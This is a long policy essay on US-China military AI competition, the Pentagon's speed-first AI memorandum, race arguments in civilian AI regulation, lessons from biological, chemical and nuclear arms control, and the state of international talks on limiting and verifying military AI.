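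The United States and China are both using AI in their militaries. The United States has Maven and GenAI.mil and has used AI in a war. The Decoder reported that China gave uncrewed vehicles and autonomous combat aircraft a central place in its September 2025 parade. Two committees of the US House of Representatives found in November 2026 that China's military was using DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models in cyber exercises, according to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). The committees' chairmen had a reason to look for alarming examples because they want tighter restrictions on Chinese AI, but they also reported that the military wanted models for medical records.

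It is much harder to show that one side bought something because the other had it. The best American example is Replicator, a Biden-era plan to buy thousands of cheap drones, particularly for use in the Pacific, where China is the obvious opponent. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group later absorbed it. But Lieutenant General Steven Whitney pointed to Ukraine, where drones change within weeks, when he explained the 2027 request to reporters. The public text of Hegseth's memorandum does not mention China. American planners may be learning from other countries' wars as much as responding to the PLA.

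China has reacted most clearly to export controls, which gave Beijing another reason to build up its chip industry. There is little public evidence of Chinese commanders ordering a particular AI system in response to an American one, though the PLA would be unlikely to publish it. So far, the evidence shows open rivalry and, at least in American budget requests, a rapid build-up of drones, but not the back-and-forth that would make this an arms race in Wallace's sense.

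### The sceptics' case

Scharre, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, concluded in 2021 that there was no AI arms race. Bloomberg Government had found about $5 billion of AI-related research in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, roughly 0.7 percent of the total. Scharre also argued that AI is a general technology like electricity or the internal combustion engine, not a weapon, so a country that adopts it is not necessarily arming. He expected the largest long-term advantages to come from civilian uses that make an economy more productive.

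The point about general technology still holds, since the same model can answer emails and sort intelligence. But this makes spending on military AI harder to count, which weakens any argument based on small totals. The 2027 request for autonomy was about 3.6 percent of the Pentagon's total request, although money for drones is not directly comparable with the research Bloomberg counted. Scharre's argument about spending will still hold if Congress provides only the $1 billion in the base budget.

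CEPA, a think tank, is also sceptical, arguing that profit drives AI development and that the leading firms are not building weapons. Profit still drives it, but the second claim now needs qualifying, because several of those firms supply models for classified military networks. Participants in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* questioned whether a lead in commercial technology automatically becomes a military advantage, and that doubt has held up better.

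The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that "race" is the wrong metaphor, because military AI has no finish line short of conquering or permanently disabling the rival. Knowledge also leaks to rivals, so a leader that speeds up can speed them up too. OpenAI kept quiet about how it built o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, but the release in September 2024 showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Arbel and Tokson admit that some leads last for decades, as with stealth aircraft and the most advanced lithography machines, where the knowledge is held in factories and gained through long practice.

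Scharre still saw danger in the competition, which he described as a security dilemma. He worried that militaries would rush their testing, as happened with the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under schedule pressure, its developers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. The problem later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, so this pressure exists even without a foreign rival, and talk of a race adds to it. Scharre advised governments to stop claiming there was an "AI arms race", because rivals who believed it might cut corners too.

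### The Pentagon's January 2026 memorandum

Hegseth, by contrast, used the phrase "AI arms race" in the memorandum and made speed the main standard for the department's AI work. He reasoned that because military AI is a race, "speed wins" and "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He gave no estimate of either risk.

The instructions that follow put the sentence into practice. Officials must arrange with vendors to deploy the newest models within 30 days of public release, and the ability to do so becomes a "primary procurement criterion". A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Those requirements might include parts of Directive 3000.09, though the directive has its own waiver procedure. The head of the AI office must track how quickly projects deploy, and future funding will depend mainly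 on how much people use a system and what it does for their mission.

Inkstick, a foreign-policy magazine critical of the plan, complains that this measures success by adoption rather than reliability or performance. The complaint is slightly unfair, since "mission impact" is a kind of performance. But Hegseth asked for no measure of how often a system is wrong, so a tool that officers use constantly and trust too much could score very well.

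Hegseth also ordered officials to eliminate "blockers" to data sharing, hiring, and "test and evaluation and certification", among other things. Critics can read this as an attack on testing, but it could also mean removing whatever slows tests down. His speech on the strategy, which Air University published, is equally ambiguous. The deadlines are clearer. Hegseth wants new models in use within a month, while the assessment framework that Congress demanded is not due until June 2027.

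The memorandum is good evidence of how leaders who believe in a race rank speed and safety, because Hegseth gives the race as his reason. It is not evidence that any particular test was skipped. Hegseth is also right that delay can be harmful, since soldiers can die because they lack a system that a cautious office is still reviewing. But that is also true in peacetime procurement, where nobody normally thinks it settles how much testing to do.

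### Race arguments in civilian regulation

President Trump cancelled Biden's order on AI safety reporting soon after taking office in January 2025. In July the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race". Arbel and Tokson quote its opening claim that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain economic and military benefits.

The plan's individual measures had more varied reasons. A race with China can explain cutting "red tape" for developers, but it doesn't easily explain why the plan told officials to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from a federal guide to AI risks. The plan also asked federal experts to test frontier models for national-security dangers, so it wasn't wholly deregulatory.

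The fight over state laws is a better test of the race argument, and the results are mixed. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Supporters ran advertisements warning that "we can't let China get the upper hand". The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband funding. He again cited a race with adversaries. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month.

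Europe postponed its duties for high-risk AI for different reasons. The European Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready and that many governments had been slow to appoint regulators. It also wanted to cut costs for European businesses, after Mario Draghi's 2024 report warned that they were falling behind American and Chinese ones. Dozens of companies had asked for a two-year pause. The competition here was commercial. The postponed duties had never applied to armies, so the delay could not directly help a European military.

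Chinese officials softened their 2023 rules on generative AI before adopting them. They dropped a general licensing requirement and a demand for accuracy that no developer could have met, according to Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. They kept the controls the party cared about most, which were security assessments and the duty to uphold "core socialist values". Rivalry may well have encouraged the changes, but Abiri acknowledges that the evidence about Beijing's motives is circumstantial.

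### Security arguments and commercial ones

Companies present commercial requests as matters of national security. For a 2018 Senate hearing, Mark Zuckerberg prepared talking points warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2025 OpenAI told the White House that state AI laws could hurt American competitiveness and "undermine" national security. Google asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models, also partly on security grounds. A company can sincerely believe that regulation threatens competitiveness and security, but it would save money on compliance whether or not China posed a military threat.

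One way to separate the two is to ask whether a rule would slow down a military system. A state law on software that screens job applicants would not. Civilian laws mostly exempt military use already, so they affect armies mainly through shared suppliers. A rule that delayed a new frontier model by six months could slow one down, because the Pentagon would probably have to wait for the model too. The security argument is therefore serious for the few rules on training and releasing the most powerful models. The proposed ban on enforcing state laws covered far more than those rules.

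Race arguments also don't automatically lead to deregulation. In his farewell address in January 2025, Biden called for safeguards on AI and also insisted that America, not China, must lead. Trump's party favoured lighter regulation in many industries that have nothing to do with China. The China argument probably made the Trump administration's position on AI easier to defend, especially to Democrats, but it is unlikely to have been the only reason for that position.

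### "Mutually Assured Deregulation"

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that a country should give up safety rules now, win the AI race, and write better rules afterwards. He argues that this makes sense only if a lead would last, regulation slows developers down considerably, and racing without regulation leaves the country safer overall.

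He notes that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on one set of scores shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, which is a good reason not to expect permanent dominance. But Chinese developers have still trailed by about seven months on average, so the United States has kept a lead by continually renewing it. A seven-month lead could matter more if AI speeds up AI research. Arbel and Tokson doubt that this would bring runaway growth, because chips and electricity would become the bottleneck. If they are right, hardware will matter more to the lead than the absence of safety rules.

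Abiri's argument is weakest against the assumption that regulation slows developers. He claims that good regulation often speeds up innovation, and that environmental standards helped create the carmakers Tesla and BYD. Much of the research he relies on concerns environmental rules, and one review he cites found that their effects on competitiveness were generally small. That supports the more modest claim that sensible rules do little harm to competitiveness. Europe has the most extensive AI law and no frontier developer, but this is weak evidence against him because it had none before the law either.

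His argument about overall safety is stronger. He expects that without rules, there will be easier cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, wider access to biological weapons in the medium term, and eventually a rush to deploy AI that nobody can control. All of these would harm both the winner and the loser of the race. But American rules do not bind Chinese developers, whose open-weight models trail by only months, so one country can't fix the problem Abiri's title describes by regulating on its own.

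Together, these points favour keeping rules that take developers little time to follow, such as requirements to report accidents and protect models from theft. They are much less decisive about a rule that would delay a frontier model by a year while a rival kept developing its own.

### Does a lead give a state influence over the rules?

The best reply to Abiri is that someone will set the world's AI rules, and it should be the leader one prefers. If other countries' hospitals and ministries rely on American models, those countries may also adopt American standards. A state that falls behind may end up accepting another country's standards.

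The American lead in chips works this way, since US export law applies even to chips made abroad. But that lead rests on equipment that took decades to develop. Models are much easier to replace, as the Pentagon found with Claude, and a foreign ministry that disliked American conditions could download a Chinese model. The EU influences developers without a lead, because they want to sell to its large market. Rivals may also reject rules because of who wrote them. In 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations accused "a certain developed country" of seeking "technological hegemony" and building "exclusive small clubs".

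A more convincing version of the argument is that, while American companies lead, dangerous new abilities will usually appear first in models subject to American law. Officials can then test those models and warn the owners of vulnerable systems before anybody abroad has an equivalent. This only helps a government that has tests and rules ready while its companies are ahead. A government that plans to win first and regulate later wastes the advantage, particularly if Arbel and Tokson are right that nobody ever finishes the race.

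### Where rivalry has added rules

Competition with China has also produced regulation, of which export controls are the largest example. The 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to write security standards for its AI contractors, covering insider threats, tampering and the deliberate corruption of training data. Basumallik and colleagues note that officials must weigh the standards' benefits against "slowing down" AI, but Hegseth's memorandum alone would not have required even that comparison. The act's AI Futures Steering Committee must propose safeguards and study adversaries' progress, and Senator Banks's questions about the committee in March focused on competition with China.

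The House committees that investigated the PLA's cyber exercises want a standard that would let buyers find out which model is inside a product. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contracts and critical infrastructure, but a hospital could use the same information for other reasons. In the July speech in which he called for an intelligent military, Xi also demanded "rigorous combat-oriented test and evaluation". A commander who expects to fight a capable enemy has reason to want such testing, because it can identify weapons that would fail.

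These measures mostly protect a state from its rival, by keeping out spies and saboteurs or by making weapons work in battle. Rivalry gives officials much less reason to protect people who aren't part of it, such as civilians near a target or residents whose data an agency buys. The Senate's June draft on autonomous weapons would have protected them better, but lawmakers seem to have written it more because they distrusted the Pentagon than because of anything China did.

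## Have states limited other dual-use technologies they wanted for themselves?

Rival governments have agreed to limit some dual-use technologies. The main treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons date from 1968, 1972 and 1993, and all three cover materials and equipment that civilian industry also uses. Under the chemical treaty, inspectors have confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that a member government declared, but the Soviet Union signed the biological treaty while it was expanding its germ-weapons programme.

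### Why some technologies are harder to limit

Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) traces much of the difference to the technology itself. States that sign a treaty need to see enough of each other's activities to catch cheating, but they won't accept inspections that expose their other secrets. Two features of a technology determine how hard it is to meet both conditions.

One factor is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on whether the military and civilian versions look different, whether people develop and deploy them differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. A battleship has guns and armour that freighters lack, but a fermentation tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax. Inspectors need closer access when the uses are harder to tell apart.

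The other is integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. An inspector at a uranium enrichment plant learns almost nothing about the country's tanks or aircraft, while one at a drone factory could learn about many other weapons, as well as commercial batteries and motors.

| | Easy to tell military from civilian use | Hard to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
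| Narrow use | Best prospects: long-range rockets since 1970 | Possible with intrusive inspections: nuclear material, chemical weapons |
| Wide use | Possible with restricted inspections or none: warships, aircraft, tanks | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space weapons since 1970, biological weapons since 1953 |

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies, which they divided into 29 episodes because some technologies changed over time. In 1964, for example, American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a ballistic missile freeze. The Soviet Union launched its spacecraft and its missiles with the same boosters from the same sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. The Americans stopped asking for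 inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on limits for anti-satellite weapons in three rounds of talks. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviets wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the Americans insisted was civilian. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could create an unacceptable risk by revealing too much about American space systems.

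Vaynman and Volpe count 23 of the 29 episodes as strong support for their theory, but the evidence for the dead zone is weaker than that suggests. Only five episodes fall in it. One is motor vehicles, which they list with no sign that states considered a limit, and another is biological weapons, which did get a treaty. They also score modern biological weapons and chemical weapons the same, as hard to distinguish, narrow in military use and wide in civilian use, yet they put biological weapons in the dead zone and chemical weapons among the technologies for which inspections can work. The two variables therefore can't explain on their own why the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors and the biological weapons treaty doesn't.

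### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. It allows them to keep such agents for protective and other peaceful purposes, including research on defences.

President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers thought they were unreliable in battle and added little for a country with nuclear weapons. His advisers also worried that poorer states could copy a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States kept its defensive research, and by the time it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, it was not giving up anything it badly wanted.

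The Soviet Union did want biological weapons. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, a British draft of the Biological Weapons Convention included on-site verification and a ban on research, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both. At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the expanded programme by far the largest and most sophisticated of its kind that any nation has undertaken.

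Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which the government set up in the early 1970s as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. It did some real pharmaceutical work, and its laboratories and fermentation tanks looked like those of any vaccine maker. Behind this cover, its scientists used the new methods of genetic engineering to make microbes better suited to war.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and American officials who doubted the story had no right to inspect the site. They could have complained to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, gave the first detailed account from inside when he defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted the violation in 1992, according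 to NDU Press (2016), but senior Russian officials went back to denying it after Vladimir Putin came to power.

Soviet leaders had little reason to comply with the Biological Weapons Convention, because they were unlikely to get caught and the treaty set no penalty. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy chief, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons. Inspections would have given the Americans a way to prove that it was real.

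Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system for the convention, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft. American officials said it would not catch cheats and would endanger company secrets and biodefence work. Vaynman and Volpe describe almost exactly this problem, in which inspections reveal too little to catch cheating and too much to protect secrets. The US government also had secret work of its own to protect. Weeks later The New York Times reported that the CIA had secretly built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, without live germs, to study the threat. The officials involved considered this defensive and legal, but they would have had trouble accepting the same explanation from Moscow.

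### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons. Members must declare their stockpiles and destroy them while inspectors watch. They must also declare civilian plants that make or use certain dangerous chemicals, and accept inspections there. The same rules apply to every member, and each may hold up to a tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for research, medicine and protection.

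Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) stayed at the destruction plants while they operated and watched the work on closed-circuit television. Eight members had declared stockpiles, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. In July 2023 the OPCW confirmed that the United States had destroyed the last munition from these stockpiles, bringing the total destroyed to 72,304 tonnes. The work finished 11 years after the treaty's final deadline, but no other treaty has eliminated so much of a weapon that major powers had in large numbers.

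The major powers had good reasons to comply. Their stockpiles were old and expensive to guard, and nerve gas is of limited use against soldiers with masks and protective suits. Chemical companies accepted the inspections because they had pressed negotiators for rules to protect trade secrets. The treaty also restricts trade in some chemicals with non-members, so companies benefited when their countries joined.

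OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) lists documented uses of chemical weapons in Iraq, Malaysia, Syria and Britain. Not all of these were violations by member governments. The Islamic State carried out attacks in Iraq, and the nerve agent that killed the half-brother of North Korea's leader in Malaysia in 2017 probably came from North Korea, which has never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence for a nerve-agent attack in Salisbury in 2018. Russia denies this, and had told the OPCW the year before the attack that it had destroyed its whole stockpile.

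Syria is the best-documented case of cheating. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 to avoid American air strikes, after a sarin attack killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared weapons at 26 locations, according to Associated Press (2026), and inspectors verified the destruction of what it had declared. Bashar al-Assad's forces then used sarin again in 2017 and chlorine in 2018. The OPCW reported for years that the declaration was incomplete and suspended some of Syria's membership rights in 2021, but it couldn't find the missing weapons.

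Inspectors found some of Syria's chemical weapons only after Assad lost power in December 2024. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that the new government handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents and that the cache included rockets of the type used in Ghouta. In August 2026 the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs, according to *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). Even Syria's current ambassador to the OPCW doubts that the country's declaration will ever be completely accurate.

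For such cases, the convention lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. No member has done so, probably because a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and a successful one might reveal the accuser's intelligence sources.

Governments also kept an exception for themselves in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets police use tear gas but bans armies from using it as a weapon. Laboratories have confirmed the presence of CS, a common tear gas, in grenade and soil samples that Ukraine collected near the front. The OPCW, which oversees the treaty, cannot verify that governments use such chemicals only for policing, because members don't have to accept regular inspections of them. The national-security exemption in the EU's AI Act creates a similar difficulty, since the same product is legal or illegal depending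 on a purpose that outsiders can't see.

Lack of money is another weakness. The United States has stopped funding work to find and destroy chemical weapons, according to *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz 2026).

### Nuclear material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is openly unequal. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons, and every other member promised not to acquire any. The five promised only to negotiate towards disarmament. The American and Russian arsenals have had no binding limit since the last treaty restricting them expired in February 2026.

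The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the other members' promises through safeguards, which work much like an audit. A country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors measure it and compare the results with the country's records. They use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone moves the material between visits, and aim to notice in time if enough for a bomb goes missing. The IAEA says it carried out more than 3,000 inspections and other field checks in 2024, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the agency had nearly 1,400 cameras in place in 2025 and verified more than 24,000 seals. The five recognised nuclear powers accept safeguards only at selected facilities, under what Nuclear Engineering International describes as "voluntary offer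 agreements", which let them withdraw material from safeguards.

Nuclear safeguards can work because nobody can build a nuclear weapon without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes specialised plants. Inspectors have a mixed record of catching cheats. In 1992 they analysed samples from North Korea and found that it had probably separated more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb. Inspectors did not discover Iraq's secret enrichment programme until after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then sought wider access to undeclared sites. In 2002 an Iranian exile group, not inspectors, publicly exposed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz.

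Iran also shows that inspectors can lose track of nuclear material when they lose access. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations, and Israel began bombing the country the next day. Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian-language service of Radio Free Europe, reported in September 2026 that the agency still could not say how much remained of the 440.9 kilograms of 60-percent-enriched uranium that Iran had before the attacks. That stock contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the agency's 25-kilogram threshold for a possible weapon.

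Most countries have complied because in return they got help with civilian nuclear power and some assurance that their neighbours were not building bombs, and many already had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. The superpowers also pressured those that hesitated. West German officials complained in 1967 that Soviet inspectors might steal industrial secrets, but according to Vaynman and Volpe they also saw that inspections could reassure the Soviet Union and so make an attack on Germany less likely. India, Israel and Pakistan decided the bargain was not good enough, never joined, and built nuclear weapons.

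### What the great powers gave up

The equal bans covered weapons that at least some of the great powers had come to see as expensive or of little use. When they thought a weapon was essential, they wrote a treaty that let them keep it. This is discouraging for a general ban on military AI, because American and Chinese leaders both describe AI as central to their future forces.

An unequal arrangement would suit the leading AI states better, and American chip controls are already somewhat like this. But the nuclear treaty offered benefits to the countries that gave up weapons, and the superpowers agreed that fewer nuclear states would be better. China has no reason to join an AI treaty as one of the countries that must go without the restricted technology.

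The cases also suggest that routine inspections are much better at confirming what a government has declared than at finding what it has hidden. Defectors exposed Biopreparat, war exposed Iraq's nuclear programme, and a change of government exposed Syria's chemical one. An AI agreement would probably depend just as much on insiders, including company employees, being able to report violations without fleeing the country.

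### Where AI falls on the two variables

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in a "dead zone" where arms control is unlikely, because inspectors who could tell military AI from civilian AI would see too many other secrets. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies their two variables, how easily military uses can be told from civilian ones and how widely the technology is integrated into both sectors, and concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

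This is a forecast, since AI was not among the technologies that Vaynman and Volpe tested. They excluded technologies that only improve other weapons, and they describe AI as an "enabling technology". They also treat AI as a single category, but training a frontier model raises different problems from deploying an autonomous weapon or using AI in nuclear command.

Frontier training is in the dead zone if a treaty tries to stop only military training. An inspector might confirm that a data centre was training a large model and still not know whether anyone would use the model to choose targets, because the developer might not know either. A treaty could avoid this problem by limiting every training run above a certain size, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would then only have to measure the size of the run, but they would still be inside a building full of commercial secrets. Training would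 therefore belong with warships and aircraft, for which states accept restricted inspections. However, the limit would also apply to models meant for hospitals and schools.

Limits on autonomous weapons are hard to verify because the autonomy is in the software. An observer can see that a drone carries a missile, but not whether its program waits for a person's approval before firing. Engineers could remove that step with an update after inspectors left. Checking the code properly would reveal how the weapon recognises targets, which its owner would want to hide from an enemy. A ban on autonomy is therefore in the dead zone, while a cap on the number or size of armed drones would be easier to check.

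States could also limit how they use such weapons. Vaynman and Volpe recommend this for technologies in the dead zone, because outsiders can often observe the effects of an attack. They admit that outsiders would detect a violation only after the damage is done. Limits on autonomy are also hard to verify this way, because the wreckage may look the same whether a person or a program chose the target.

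A limit on AI in nuclear command would be hard to verify, even though only nine countries have nuclear weapons, the command systems have one main job, and there is no civilian version that could disguise a military one. Inspectors would have to establish whether a human still makes the decision to launch. Satellites cannot show this, and no state would let a rival inspect the system to find out. The framework does not account for this obstacle because integration measures what inspectors might learn about other systems, not how secret the inspected system is.

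A limit on AI in nuclear command might still hold without inspections. A leader who lets software launch nuclear weapons risks destroying his own country because of a false alarm, so each side has a selfish reason to keep people in charge. The American and Chinese presidents endorsed human control over nuclear use in 2024. But the Americans wrongly assumed that their rival would see as little value in biological weapons as they did, and a state that feared a surprise attack on its leaders might similarly see value in automatic retaliation.

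### How far the comparisons hold

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls nuclear policy a "satisfactory template" for AI arms control, but argues that humanity can't yet achieve such control safely. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) is more cautious. It finds that both technologies involve dual-use facilities and sensitive information, but notes that nuclear negotiators had already seen what the weapons could do, while some of AI's dangers remain speculative.

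The most serious difference is that AI models can be copied. Inspectors could watch the last American rocket go through the destruction plant, but nobody can prove that a government has deleted its last copy of a model. The theft of the NSA's hacking tools also showed that a state may not be able to keep its own copies secure. Germs are closer to AI than uranium is, because a laboratory can regrow a stockpile from one small vial. The largest treaty violation by a major power was also of the biological treaty.

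Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons. The chemical weapons treaty suggests that private ownership need not prevent inspections, since the companies that own most of the world's chemical plants have accepted inspections. But those companies earned very little from chemical weapons, while frontier AI developers sell to armed forces. Nuclear inspectors can also do their job without seeing most of the valuable research, whereas AI inspectors might need to examine developers' most valuable secrets, their models and training methods.

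AI also changes faster than diplomats negotiate. Negotiations on the chemical treaty took more than a decade. The treaty covers new inventions by banning any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, listed or not, and an AI treaty could similarly define its limits by purpose or effect. But inspectors still need lists to know where to look. The Soviet Union developed the Novichok nerve agents in the 1970s and 1980s, and members added them to the treaty's lists only in 2019, after the Salisbury attack.

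The usual reply to these objections is that advanced chips are scarce and physical, like enriched uranium, so officials can count them even if they can't count copies of a model. Technical checks on the chips might also help show how their owners use them. This is a good answer for large-scale training, but tracking chips has the same gaps as export controls. It does little to limit small models, or existing large ones, which can run on far fewer chips than they took to train.

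Chips are also harder to account for than uranium. Ordinary businesses buy them by the million, and smugglers have moved them in very large numbers. The amount that matters also keeps shrinking, by 36-fold in two years if the sixfold annual estimate is right. Nuclear inspectors have never faced anything similar. If the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 they watch for today shrank at that rate, in two years they would have to detect about 700 grams with the same seals and cameras.

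## Could states agree on and verify limits to military AI?

No treaty deals specifically with military AI, and no international inspector has the right to look for it. Since 2023 governments have produced declarations, resolutions and mandates, most of them about how militaries use AI. Research on verification, or how parties to an agreement check that others comply, has mostly covered the training of very large models. Diplomats have therefore focused mostly on promises that are especially hard to check.

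### What governments have signed

| Text | Date | Supporters | Notable absentees or opponents | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration on military AI | February 2023, revised that November | Nearly 60 states, including the US | China, Russia | None |
| UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons | Each December, 2023 to 2025 | More than 150 states each time | Russia each time, the US in 2025 | None |
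| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons | November 16, 2024 | US, China | Two-country statement | None |
| REAIM "Pathways to Action" | February 5, 2026 | 45 states | US, China | None |
| Trump–Xi understanding on human involvement | November 19, 2026 | US, China | Two-country understanding | None, and known mainly from an American official |
| Geneva mandate on autonomous weapons | November 21, 2026 | Adopted by consensus of a 128-party treaty | None | Starts drafting but limits no weapon |

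The United States wrote the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it promise to review the legality of their systems, have senior officials oversee the riskiest ones, test them, and keep a way to switch them off. The Pentagon's own rules already required much of this, so it had to change little to comply. The February 2023 draft also asked states to keep humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons, but the version that states endorsed in November left this out.

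American diplomats launched the declaration at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague. More than 50 countries supported that summit's own text, and more than 60 supported the next one, agreed in Seoul in 2024, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies. Support fell at the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, where only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed its text, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. The list of supporters in REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later grew to 45, including Britain, France, Pakistan, Turkey and Ukraine.

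The United States had signed both earlier texts and China the first, but neither signed this one. It contains 20 voluntary principles, such as human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and sharing information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that tension between Washington and its European allies made some other countries reluctant to sign too. Two weeks later, the United States and China both joined a declaration in New Delhi about AI in general, which called for it to be secure and trustworthy but contained no concrete commitments, according to AFP (2026).

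The United States voted for the UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, but joined Russia in opposing the one in 2025. That year both countries also opposed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command. These resolutions keep the subject on the UN's agenda, but the Assembly cannot make states follow them.

### The Geneva talks

The longest-running talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. In *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters. JURIST's *UN arms conference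 falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) instead describes those states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. But the CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened over five days. By Thursday evening, somebody had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". On Friday, delegates discussed a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still called for negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 both had been removed. An expert group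 will now "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

Løvold works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, and his account relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. He blames both the United States and Russia, but the objections he describes from the last night are all Russian, so it is unclear how hard the Americans pushed. JURIST reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Russia has a point, since that law already requires an army to distinguish soldiers from civilians whatever software it uses. But it does not settle how much of that decision an army may leave to a machine, and most of the other governments wanted a treaty to settle this.

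China has said it supports a ban, but only on a very narrow class of weapons. In a 2022 paper for the same talks, it described unacceptable systems as ones that, among other things, kill indiscriminately and cannot be switched off once they start. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban defined this way would restrict them very little.

States that want stricter limits could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW without the holdouts, as others did with landmines in the 1990s. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty and would probably stay out of this one. The treaty might still make autonomous weapons less respectable and harder to export, but its members could not inspect the largest military powers.

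### Washington and Beijing

The most direct talks about military AI are between the United States and China. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They set up no way to verify compliance, and Biden had only two months left in office.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, at a summit in Washington, they set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the Americans write "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese write "AI". Neither announcement mentions any limits. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant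 to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

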